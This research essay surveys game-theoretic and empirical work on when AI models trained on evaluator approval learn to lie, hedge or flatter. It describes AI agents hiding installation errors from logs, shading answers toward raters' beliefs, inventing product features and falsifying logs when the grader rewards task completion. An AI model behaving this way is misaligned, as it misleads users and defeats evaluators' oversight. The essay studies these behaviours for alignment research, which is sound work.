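Better detection can increase lying if it is still too weak to deter lies. As p rises from 0.01 to 0.19, the reviewer throws out more false claims, which makes the remaining claims more believable. The share of insecure patches with a false claim can therefore rise from 51% to 62%. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* finds a similar effect when the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will report. While detection is weak, the sender offsets any improvement by lying more, and neither side ends up better or worse off. The receiver benefits only once detection is strong enough.

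Mixtures of this kind may be common in nature. Biologists often study them in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child can signal need. According to *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, John Maynard Smith showed that complete honesty in this game requires a fairly costly signal. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) argue that partial honesty needs no significant cost and explains communication between animals with conflicting interests at least as plausibly as complete honesty does.

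Quanta Magazine (2013) reports that partial honesty was stable with both cheap and costly signals, and that simulated populations could evolve to reach it. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* similarly reports that in Spence's education game, players who adjust their behaviour step by step seldom reach full separation, while partly informative mixtures play an important role. Training also changes a model's behaviour step by step, so it may never reach an honest equilibrium even if one exists in theory.

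Evidence from people is more limited. Számadó and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests developed partly informative signaling. The experiment compared them only with players whose interests matched, so it is unclear whether the cost of signaling or something else kept the signals partly honest.

### When disbelief is the only penalty

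Some evaluators can't fine a sender but can still respond to a detected lie in a way the sender dislikes. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that this threat can support full honesty even when detection is rare.

In the testing example, an honest report leads the user to buy 4 hours less than the model wants. The model's loss is the square of that difference, so a successful lie can reduce its loss by at most 16. Suppose the user responds to a detected lie by buying either nothing or 100 hours, whichever is further from the model's figure. The purchase is then at least 50 hours away from what the model wanted, a loss of roughly 2,500. Because this loss is so much larger than the possible gain, a detection probability of 0.6% is enough to keep the model honest. Balbuzanov's formula gives a minimum of about 4% for a bias of 10 hours and 20% for a bias of 20 hours. Above 25 hours,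 imperfect detection can't support full honesty.

The threat is less convincing than it looks from the numbers, because a user who catches a model exaggerating a need of 40 hours has no obvious reason to respond by buying 100 hours or none. That response makes sense only if the user believes that any model that lies must have an extreme need, and nothing contradicts this belief because no model lies in this equilibrium. Full honesty is therefore possible under weak detection but not guaranteed, since Crawford and Sobel's vaguer equilibria also remain possible.

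If the model has to state exact figures, full honesty fails again when detection is nearly perfect (above 87% for a bias of 20 hours). Suppose the user punishes some detected lies by buying 100 hours. A model that needs 80 hours but is biased toward 100 can then get 100 by telling one of those lies, because the user will probably detect it.

Balbuzanov shows that vague language solves this problem. Suppose the model can say "at least 80 hours" and the user always buys the fewest hours consistent with that claim, which is 80. The model would be lying if the software needed only 60 hours, and would get less than it wants if the software needed 90. It therefore makes this claim only when the software needs 80 hours, so the user learns the exact number.

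These results rely on a sender with a limited bias. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes a 2018 analysis by Dziuda and Salas of a sender that always wants a higher response. In that analysis, senders with poor work claim it is excellent, and everyone else tells the truth. Senders with middling work stay honest because the receiver assumes that any detected liar has poor work, so being caught would leave them worse off than telling the truth.

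For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the sender's payoff rises linearly with the receiver's estimate. If the receiver detects half of all lies, senders below 40 falsely claim to be above 60. The receiver correctly identifies the quality of senders between 40 and 60, but estimates a quality of 60 for every undetected claim above 60. Lies are most common among the highest claims, and half of the undetected claims of 100 are false.

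The middle group of honest senders shrinks as detection weakens. The receiver can correctly identify 69% of senders when p is 0.9, 20% when p is 0.5, and 3% when p is 0.1. At p = 0.1, almost half of senders lie, and the receiver treats nearly every sender as average.

In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver decides whether to check a claim, at a cost. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, high-quality senders make exact, true claims, low-quality senders imitate them, and the receiver checks some of these claims at random. Senders in the middle all make the same vague but true claim. The receiver never checks it because these senders are too similar in quality for a check to be worth its cost. The information from the checks is worth only as much as they cost, so the receiver benefits from checking only because it deters lies.

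A receiver that already expects high quality stops checking, because too few claims would be false to make a check worthwhile. Without checks, the receiver learns nothing from the claims of a sender that always wants a higher response. An evaluator whose model is usually right may be in this receiver's position.

Sadakane and Tam also find that a receiver can do better by learning only whether a claim is false than by learning the truth. The sender loses nothing by exaggerating if the receiver will then learn the true quality and respond to it, but a receiver who learns only that the sender lied can assume the worst.

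### When vagueness pays

A false claim is less likely to be detected if it is vague, because a vague claim is compatible with more facts. A reviewer can disprove "no user input reaches the database unchecked" by finding one input that does. "The patch follows good security practice" is much harder to disprove, but it is likely to bring a smaller reward.

Suppose the penalty for a detected falsehood is 4g and the reviewer would catch an exact lie half the time. The sender would then lose 1.5g on average by telling it. If the vague claim gains the sender 0.6g when it passes and the reviewer faults it only 5% of the time, the sender gains 0.37g on average. The inequality predicts honesty when the exact lie is the only alternative, but the sender does better with the vague claim than with either. Stricter checking of exact claims may therefore lead to vagueness instead of honesty.

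If the chance of catching the exact lie falls below about 0.13, the sender gains more from that lie than from the vague claim. Vagueness is most useful when exact lies are risky, so weaker detection does not always make claims vaguer.

People also seem to prefer evasion because they find it psychologically easier than lying. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which senders with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to direct lies, particularly when they could tell part of the truth, and attributes the preference to this difference. A sender with a similar aversion to false statements might become evasive even where nobody could detect a lie.

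A sender gains nothing by being vague if the evaluator gives no credit for vague answers. When Kartik allows senders to stay silent or name a range without penalty, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver reads every range as its lowest value. Such a harsh reading is harder to justify if the sender may really not know the answer.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not harm the company if it came out. One of Dye's answers, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so silence doesn't look as bad as the worst possible news.

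Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 and the sender has a chance u of not knowing it. An informed sender can prove the quality or stay silent, and an uninformed one can only stay silent. The receiver responds to silence with the average quality of all silent senders. The informed sender therefore hides any quality below a threshold T, at which proof and silence bring the same response:

T = √u/(1 + √u)

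If the sender knows the quality half the time, it hides anything below 0.41. If it knows 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.24, because silence is now stronger evidence of bad news. An AI model known for having the answer can therefore hide less by staying silent. In this theoretical model, the share of possible qualities that the sender hides depends on how confident the evaluator is that the sender knows. Stretching the range of qualities gives the sender more to know but doesn't change that share.

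This effect depends on evidence that the evaluator can still check. Otherwise, a sender with bad news could claim good news. Evidence may also take more work to produce as evaluators fall behind, for example if a reviewer needs a long explanation to verify a proof. Smith describes models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which disclosure has a cost c. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the sender always knows it, the sender hides everything below 2c. At a cost of 0.1, the sender hides the worst 20%, and at 0.5 it discloses nothing.

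Real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming, which are both reasons to disclose that don't depend on the immediate response.

The models thus predict three departures from full honesty, each with its own conditions and observable signs.

| Outcome | Condition | Observable mark |
|---|---|---|
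| Vagueness | The evaluator would probably catch an exact lie but not a vague claim, and gives some credit for vague claims | Claims are exact when the truth is favourable and become unspecific when it is not, especially on points the evaluator can check |
| Partial pooling | Lying costs are low compared with the bias, and the scale of possible claims has a top; or detection is too weak to deter lies and the evaluator becomes less trusting | Very different facts produce the same top claim, so high scores or stated confidence say little about quality |
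| Selective deception | Detection varies between claims, the sender can tell how, and p is below g/(g + F) for some of them | Claims are accurate where evaluators usually check and false more often where they cannot, with the difference visible only to a better-informed auditor |

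## What does a model learn to say when approval is the reward?

The models so far assume that the conflict of interest, described by the bias b and the gain g, is fixed before anyone sends a message. In training, the evaluator helps to create that conflict, because an AI model rewarded according to her beliefs learns to favour outputs that fit her mistakes. An approval reward is a reward of this kind, which depends on what the evaluator believes about an output rather than on what is true of it.

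Shared interest and checking therefore don't support honesty independently. A reviewer who can't recognise security holes fails to catch a false report of "secure" and also rewards the model for it.

### Reports that drift towards the evaluator's beliefs

Suppose a user asks a model by what percentage a code change will speed up a program. The evaluator starts with a belief μ about the answer, then runs a speed test that gives a noisy measurement of the true value θ. Her final estimate gives the test a weight of w and her starting belief a weight of 1 − w. If she handles evidence correctly, w is one half when the test's error has the same variance as her starting belief, and one tenth when the error's variance is nine times as large.

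She scores the report by its squared distance from her own estimate. The model knows θ, and it has learned μ and w from many earlier scores, but it can't predict the noise in the test. Since the noise averages out to zero, the report with the best expected score is her average estimate:

μ + w(θ − μ)

The table shows the result when she expects no improvement (μ = 0) and the true figure is 10%.

| Weight on evidence (w) | Best-scoring report | Points lost by reporting 10% |
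|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 81 |
| 0 | 0% | 100 |

At w = 0, the best report is always 0%, whether the change speeds up the program by 10% or by 50%. At any higher w, a reader who knew μ and w could still calculate the true figure from the report, but in practice rounding destroys much of the information. If the model reports whole percentages and w is 0.1, true figures from about 5% to 15% are all reported as 1%. A user who takes that report literally is badly misled, even though the model has no stake in how fast the program runs.

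Crawford and Sobel's model does not specify whether bias grows with the range of facts that only the sender can tell apart. Here, the distance between the truth and the best-scoring report is (1 − w) times the distance between the truth and what the evaluator expected, so the distortion is largest when the truth would surprise her most. If the possible speed-ups become four times as spread out and the test's typical error also grows fourfold, w stays the same and the typical distortion grows fourfold, as in the earlier case where bias grows as fast as the range. If her evidence stays good enough to keep w close to 1, the AI model can know far more than she does and still score best with a report close to the truth.

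The distortion also occurs only if the model can predict what the evaluator believes. Suppose half the evaluators expect no improvement and half expect 20%, while the truth is 10% and w is 0.5. The first group's estimates then average 5% and the second group's average 15%. A model that can't distinguish the groups does best to report 10%, the truth. If the wording of the question reveals the evaluator's opinion, the model does best to report 5% to the first group and 15% to the second, so better prediction again makes the model dishonest.

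An evaluator who trusts the model encourages exaggeration. Suppose she has no opinion of her own, gives the model's claim the weight 1 − w that previously went to her starting belief, and awards more points the larger she thinks the speed-up is. If the form accepts figures up to 30%, the model scores highest by always claiming 30%. When the truth is 10%, she ends up believing 12% if w is 0.9, 20% if w is 0.5 and 28% if w is 0.1. The weaker her evidence, the more the model gains by exaggerating, whereas weaker evidence pulled reports to the opinionated evaluator towards what she already thought. One would expect models to agree with users on matters where users hold views, such as politics or the merits of their own essays, and to inflate claims where users have none, such as the quality of work the model has just done.

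### Yes-men and slanted news

Economists described how people shift their answers towards an evaluator's opinion long before anyone trained a language model. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) traced this to firms' need to motivate employees. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarizes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design setting. An employee can investigate it, and the harder he works, the less noisy his estimate is. The boss has a noisier estimate of her own. If these two estimates are all anyone will ever know about the number, she can reward effort only by how close his is to hers, so he gains by moving the estimate he reports towards what he thinks she believes.

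In Prendergast's model, workers want to conform because of incentive pay, not because they dislike the truth. A flat wage would remove that wish, but also their reason to work hard. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest. He also finds that conformity causes inefficiency even when workers don't mind risk, and that it probably leads firms to centralise decisions. The equivalent in training would be to leave a model unscored on questions its evaluators can't judge, but then training wouldn't improve its answers to them.

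*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that the firm doesn't have to choose, because under an optimally designed contract the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. In the speed-up example, changing the scoring rule is enough to make the truth the model's best report. The evaluator herself shrinks the model's figure r to μ + w(r − μ) before comparing it with her estimate. The shrunken figure matches her estimate on average when r equals θ.

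This rule requires her to know how weak her own evidence is, and it penalizes false figures less as that evidence gets weaker. The expected penalty is w² times the square of the error, so a report that is wrong by 10 percentage points loses an average of 81 points when w is 0.9, 25 when it is 0.5 and only 1 when it is 0.1. At w = 0 every report scores the same. Better scoring can remove the reward for conformity, but the evaluator still needs evidence of her own to penalize false reports.

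Reputation can have the same effect as pay. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), consumers don't know how good a news source is. Because a good source is usually right, they rationally think better of a source whose reports match what they already expected. News firms therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone in the market, including the firms, worse off.

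In a simplified example, a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a minister is innocent. She also thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be good, meaning it is always right, or bad, meaning it guesses at random. She therefore expects a good paper to report innocence 80% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, so a report of innocence raises her confidence that the paper is good from 50% to 62%. A report of guilt lowers it to 29%. If the minister is guilty, an honest paper loses standing with her by reporting it.

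Gentzkow and Shapiro find that slant is less severe when consumers receive independent evidence of the truth. In the example, a reader who later learns that the minister was guilty becomes 67% confident in a paper that reported the guilt, and knows that one reporting innocence is bad. If the truth comes out at least a third of the time, a newspaper that cares only about its average reputation does best to report the guilt. Occasional feedback can therefore be enough to encourage honest reporting, as occasional detection was in the models of lying, as long as the feedback reaches the people who determine the newspaper's reputation.

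### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An AI model that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an early formal account of what training does in that situation. It covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices.

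In this analysis, a human compares two runs of a task but sees only a log of each. She infers from the logs what happened and tends to choose the run she believes went better. The learning algorithm assumes she saw everything, so it treats her choice as a judgment of what actually happened. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each run looks to her, and training then finds the policy whose runs look best to her on average.

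The policy that looks best to the human may not be the best one. Lang and colleagues measure how far she overestimates some runs and underestimates others. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases her average overestimation and looks better to her. It shows overjustification if it reduces her underestimation but achieves less of what she wants. They prove that if training picks a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy looks worse to her, the chosen policy must show at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

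To see why, suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 8, while another is worth 7 but looks worth 9. The human underestimates the best policy by 2 points and overestimates the other by 2, so her error shifts upwards by 4 points between them. Any policy that is worse than the best one but looks better shifts her error upwards, which can happen only if her overestimates grow or her underestimates shrink. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a lower bound. The error must shift by at least as much as the true value falls, which is 3 points in this example.

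Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. A failed installation normally leaves an error in the log, but the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the human can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose she values an open failure at −5, a hidden one at −7 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt at 0. She then prefers a log without an error to an open failure unless she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 71%. If she thinks the chance is lower, training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

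A human who is too trusting can lose through concealment, but one who is too sceptical can also lose, because the agent learns to pad its output. In the paper's other example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging. The human would rather not read the long output, but if she suspects that a silent log means the agent skipped the work, training teaches the agent to produce it anyway. This is overjustification, and nothing in the log is false. The long output is like an education that teaches nothing useful, because the agent gives up something of value to prove that it did the work.

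In small simulations, the agent switched between open and hidden errors exactly where the theory predicted, and the logging example matched the prediction in all but four of the settings tested. The evaluators in these simulations were formulas, and the agents chose from a few possible actions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often language models behave this way.

A natural fix is to tell the algorithm what the human can see and how she interprets it. That solved the NumPy example, because the algorithm could then work out what she wanted from her choices. It didn't solve the CUDA example in general. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the algorithm can never learn from her choices whether she minds the messages being off. A reward that strongly favours switching them off would fit all her feedback.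 The informed algorithm found the best policy in three of four test cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

### From missing information to missing expertise

A human who sees the whole log may still not understand it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the analysis to this case, which is closer to the capability gap. Lang and Forré describe an output by its features, such as whether a proof is correct, and distinguish the features it has from those the evaluator believes it has. Her feedback depends only on the features she believes it has, even if she has read every line.

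Suppose an evaluator values both correctness and clarity but believes that every clear proof is correct and every unclear one is wrong. An algorithm can learn from her scores only the combined value she places on the two, so it can't tell whether she would accept a clear proof if she knew it contained an error. If she also scores some short proofs whose correctness she can judge separately from their clarity, the algorithm can work out how much she values each and apply those values to longer proofs. Lang and Forré prove more generally that this uncertainty disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

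The method still needs something to identify the true features of a long proof, and the suggestion is to adapt large AI models to do this. The work is purely theoretical, and a model adapted this way might represent what a human would believe about the proof instead of whether the proof is correct.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines what happens as training optimises a flawed reward more strongly. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. In the paper's idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

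Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time before this training, and agreement earns 1 point more than correction. After training, it agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If it had agreed only 1% of the time at first, those figures would be 3% and 7%. A model that is already confident of the right answer is thus much harder to push into agreeing, which ought to favour more capable models. However, Shapira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which sycophancy rose with model size.

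The extra point for agreement comes from the people who compare the responses, but their usually preferring agreement doesn't guarantee it. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the learned reward depends on the average of the log-odds, which near-unanimous verdicts affect strongly. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine of ten equally common pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the learned reward favours correction. This means a few falsehoods that almost all raters recognise can outweigh many that most raters miss.

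Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they drew several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Approval rewards therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, but the questions had known answers, which the reward models may well have learned. The share of prompts that reward agreement could be larger on topics the reward models have learned less about.

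They also suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistake. We would expect this from the speed-up example, since a model can shade its answer toward the rater's belief when the prompt reveals it.

These analyses treat training as a change in how often a model gives certain responses. Training may also teach a model to act on what it thinks the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning in the family of OpenAI's o3 model. Some copies believed that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and other copies believed the reverse. The belief had little effect on how often the model broke an explicit promise or falsified a log at the early stage,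 but a much larger effect at the late stage. The evidence covers one family of models and two tasks, but it suggests that honesty learned under an approval reward may last only while the model expects honesty to score well.

### Rewards that bypass belief

Developers can avoid rewarding an evaluator's mistaken beliefs by basing the reward on an automatic check. They can run tests on a program, for example, or use a proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal proof. A confident summary doesn't change either result. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a reward of this kind favours wrong answers, somebody specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from human preferences can favour wrong answers because it reproduces those preferences faithfully.

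Later outcomes can serve the same purpose where no test exists. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the simulated customer could not and had to rely on the assistant's advice. In ordinary training, the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation. In the alternative, the customer rated it only after a program had simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the customer's requirements.

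With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the average benefit to customers fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants trained on either immediate ratings or outcomes. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5 respectively. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, satisfaction was 2.65 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.71 for the one trained on outcomes, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%.

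The simulation works because the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated result. Saying that a television has a higher resolution doesn't change the screen the customer receives. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the model itself predicts the outcomes, because errors in its predictions don't depend on what the assistant says, so they give it no reason to mislead. But the simulation can penalize a false claim only if it gets the relevant fact right. The television's resolution could be looked up in a table, but no such table exists for the undiscovered holes in a patch.

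Each alternative to approval covers some claims and leaves others to judgement.

| Source of reward | Claims it can settle | Claims it leaves to belief |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program gives the right output for the inputs tested | The code is secure, easy to maintain or what the user meant |
| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from stated assumptions | The formal statement captures the original question |
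| Later outcomes | A forecast came true, or a purchase met its purpose | The advice avoided a rare or distant harm, or other advice would have done worse |

Penalties for detected deception can extend this coverage if a reliable check confirms each accusation. Li and colleagues prove that a model will be honest when the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from the evaluator's errors. This has the same form as the earlier condition pF ≥ (1 − p)g, except that the gain now comes from the evaluator's errors and so grows as the capability gap widens.

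Even a perfect test may score only part of an output. If the login page passes every test, the patch earns full reward whether the model writes "secure" or "I did not examine the library" in its report. The tests give the model no reason either to lie about the library or to mention it. If a person also rates the report, the model again learns to write whichever of the two earns more approval.

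## What happens in animals and expert markets when the receiver cannot judge?

Biologists and economists have studied many receivers who cannot fully judge the signals they get. Some could check the signals but find it not worth the effort, while others lack the knowledge to check. Employers who read job applications have recently lost a signal they used to rely on. Researchers can use these cases to test the theory on real senders, although none fully matches the gap between an AI model and its evaluator.

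### When checking costs too much

Zahavi's account of honest signals focused on the burden they place on the sender. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, pointed out that they often burden the receiver too. A red deer stag can judge a rival's strength by how fast he roars, but a stag guarding females roars slowly at first. The challenger has to roar at his own full rate to make the rival do the same, and both may end up exhausted. Antlers are easy to inspect, but the feature that makes a signal hard to fake, such as its duration, often also makes it slow to judge.

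If a full check takes more effort or risk than the extra information is worth, the receiver does better to rely on a less reliable signal that is easier to assess. Many birds have "badges of status", patches of plumage that rivals treat as a sign of fighting ability. A weak bird can have a strong bird's badge, so bluffing is possible. Dawkins and Guilford argue that receivers limit bluffing by occasionally "probing", or challenging, a badge wearer. Probing is most worthwhile when bluffers are common, because the challenger is then less likely to face a strong opponent.

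Suppose a bird gains 4 units from food if it challenges a bluffer and loses 1 unit from injuries if it challenges a strong rival. Challenging benefits the bird on average only if more than 20% of badge wearers are bluffers, so bluffing can spread to about that level before challenges limit it. If the injuries take away 4 units instead, the level rises to 50%. If the food is then worth 16 units, the level falls back to 20%. This fits an observation that Dawkins and Guilford cite, that birds were more likely to respect badges when food was scattered and each contest mattered less.

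Their argument is verbal, but evidence from corncrakes gives it some support. The pitch of a male's call is a good guide to his size, but other corncrakes ignored it unless they could compare calls directly.

Dawkins and Guilford's argument applies to evaluators who have the skill to check a model's work but would need too much time or effort to do it. If fifty more patches are waiting, a reviewer who could find a security hole in a day may still approve a patch because it passes its tests and has a confident summary. The reviewer then catches fewer problems even though the model is no more capable than before. The analogy with animals fails when the reviewer also lacks the skill, because a stag that puts energy into a roaring contest does learn how strong its rival is, while an unskilled reviewer could spend the day and still miss the hole.

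### Claws that look stronger than they are

A male fiddler crab has one greatly enlarged claw, which it uses to attract mates and fight rivals. If it loses this claw, it grows another. Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000), in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, found that in the species *Uca annulipes* the new claw is lighter than an original of the same length, works less well as a weapon and takes less energy to signal with. Rivals can see a claw's length but can't tell by sight whether it has regrown.

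Fighting exposes the difference between regrown and original claws. Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell studied a related species, *Uca mjoebergi*, in which males usually challenge rivals with claws of similar size. According to *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, an account of their work, males with regrown claws tend to lose when defending a burrow against an intruder with a strong original claw.

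Rivals can also adapt without learning to tell regrown claws from original ones. *Fighting with an unreliable weapon* reports that in a third species, *Uca lactea*, males with regrown claws beat males with original claws in 41.7% of cases. The males with original claws often persisted against larger opponents, and they won 42.9% of the time when the opponent's regrown claw was longer than their own. By relying less on claw size, they limited how much a bluffer could gain. Males with long original claws presumably face more persistent opponents too, just as a sceptical reviewer rejects true claims along with false ones.

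About 7% of males in the *Uca mjoebergi* study had misleading claws, but in other fiddler crab populations between 10% and 45% of males have regrown ones. The 45% figure conflicts with Dawkins and Guilford's prediction that cheats stay uncommon, but the crabs are a poor test of it because the number of bluffers depends on injuries as well as on how rivals respond. A male grows a weak claw because he lost a strong one, and he probably can't grow an exact replacement. For the same reason, the claw may not count as functional deception in the full sense, which requires a signal to persist because it misleads. False reports from an AI model have no such limit, since training can make them more common as long as they earn more reward.

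### Experts who diagnose and sell

When a mechanic says that a car needs new brakes, most drivers can't tell whether it does, even after the repair. Economists call such products and services credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines them as products whose buyers can observe how useful the product turned out to be but can't judge whether it was the type or quality they needed. Sometimes buyers also can't tell which quality they received. The paper lists software among its examples, along with repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

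The seller can cheat by doing more than the customer needs (overtreatment), doing too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), or charging for work they didn't do (overcharging). Better-informed customers seem to fare differently. In a Swiss study that Dulleck and colleagues cite, the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. That could reflect overtreatment of patients who know less, but doctors may also choose surgery less often.

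Taxi rides allow a cleaner comparison, because an experienced driver is unlikely to take a long detour out of excessive caution. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent passengers who differed in what they appeared to know on taxi rides across Athens. An earlier working paper with the same title (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) describes the passengers' roles. The "local" gave the destination in Greek. Another passenger also spoke Greek, but said they didn't know the city and asked whether the driver knew the address. The "foreigner" asked the same question in English, which suggested that they didn't know the Greek fare system either.

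In *Don't get taken for a ride*, Balafoutas (2013) found that taxi drivers hardly ever took locals on detours, based on 348 rides on 16 routes. Detours were about twice as long on average for foreigners and for Greek speakers from out of town. Drivers overcharged about 20% of foreigners and about 5% of Greek speakers. Passengers' apparent income made no clear difference, and most drivers served passengers honestly.

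This is close to selective deception. Drivers took longer routes with Greek visitors, who seemed not to know the way, but rarely falsified their bills, because the visitors probably knew the fares. Of the two practices, only falsifying a bill involves a false statement. The two Greek speakers differed only in a question and a short explanation, so comparing them is especially informative. Speaking English changes more than how much a passenger seems to know, because a foreigner may also find it harder to complain.

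The passengers were equally able to detect fraud in every role, but the driver's estimate of what they would notice varied. According to the working paper, the passengers carried satellite loggers that recorded the route, which the researchers used to calculate the correct fare. The experiment therefore bears most directly on one part of the capability gap, the model's ability to predict its evaluator. If an AI model can infer from a question that the user is a beginner, it can find the weak checks in the same way.

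Drivers also respond to how much passengers care about checking. In Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, every passenger claimed to be unfamiliar with Athens, but half also asked for a receipt and said that their employer would pay. Quartz reports that over 400 rides, the passengers who mentioned an employer were 17% more likely to overpay and paid 7% higher fares. The drivers added false charges rather than taking longer routes. These passengers seemed to know as much as the others, but they had less reason to object. An evaluator who loses nothing by approving bad work might invite the same treatment.

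### Which safeguards protected customers

Dulleck and colleagues tested four safeguards in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Each customer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could tell which. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points, and a major repair, which solved either problem, cost 6. A repair was worth 10 points to the customer if it solved the problem and nothing if it didn't. Sellers set their prices before customers decided whether to trade.

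Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem but could still overcharge. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the repair actually made but could make the wrong one. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had met before, and with competition, they could choose among four sellers. The experiment ran all 16 possible combinations of these conditions for 16 rounds each. The table compares the results with no safeguard and with each safeguard alone.

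| Safeguard | Customers who traded | Serious problems left unsolved | Minor repairs billed as major | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |

The second and third columns of percentages cover only customers who traded. Liability was the only safeguard that worked well by itself, although customers paid somewhat higher prices with it. Without liability, the other three safeguards together achieved only 46% of the possible gains.

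The experiment imposed liability by removing the seller's option to do too little. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to establish that the repair failed. Dulleck and colleagues note that this can be difficult or impossible in medicine, where a court can't easily verify a patient's pain. The same difficulty arises in making an AI developer liable for insecure patches, or in basing a model's reward on whether its patches prove secure. Liability therefore still requires someone to check, but they can do so after the work is done and examine the result rather than the seller's claims.

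In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well. If a seller charges 6 for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, each brings a profit of 4, so the seller has no financial reason to choose the wrong one. But sellers set prices with equal profits only about 4% of the time. They more often charged 6 and 8, which made the minor repair more profitable. Customers could then be sure they had received the repair they paid for, but not that it was the one they needed. A log of an AI model's actions has the same weakness if it shows that the model ran a security test but not whether it was the right test.

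Customers could detect undertreatment from their own payoff, since a failed repair was worth nothing to them. But the seller had already been paid, and in the basic version the customer couldn't recognise that seller again, so the seller lost little by being caught. Customers did become warier after an insufficient repair, trading only 32% of the time in the next round, compared with 57% after a successful one.

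When customers could recognise sellers, they traded more often and sellers overcharged them less, but undertreatment didn't fall. On average, these customers earned less than they would have by refusing to trade. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may make customers too trusting. They cite other experiments in which reputation helped far more, and suggest this was because customers there always discovered cheating.

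### When the conflict of interest can change

According to the working paper, a taxi driver in Athens earned €0.66 for each extra daytime kilometre and shared none of it with the taxi's owner. The tariff was the same for every passenger, so the experiment changed how likely drivers thought they were to be caught, but not what they gained by cheating. Costs were also fixed in the laboratory, although sellers could change how profitable cheating was by the prices they chose.

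When an AI model is rewarded for approval, by contrast, the gain depends on the evaluator's mistakes, so the taxi experiment may understate the danger for AI models. But developers can change what they reward, unlike a passenger, who can't change the tariff.

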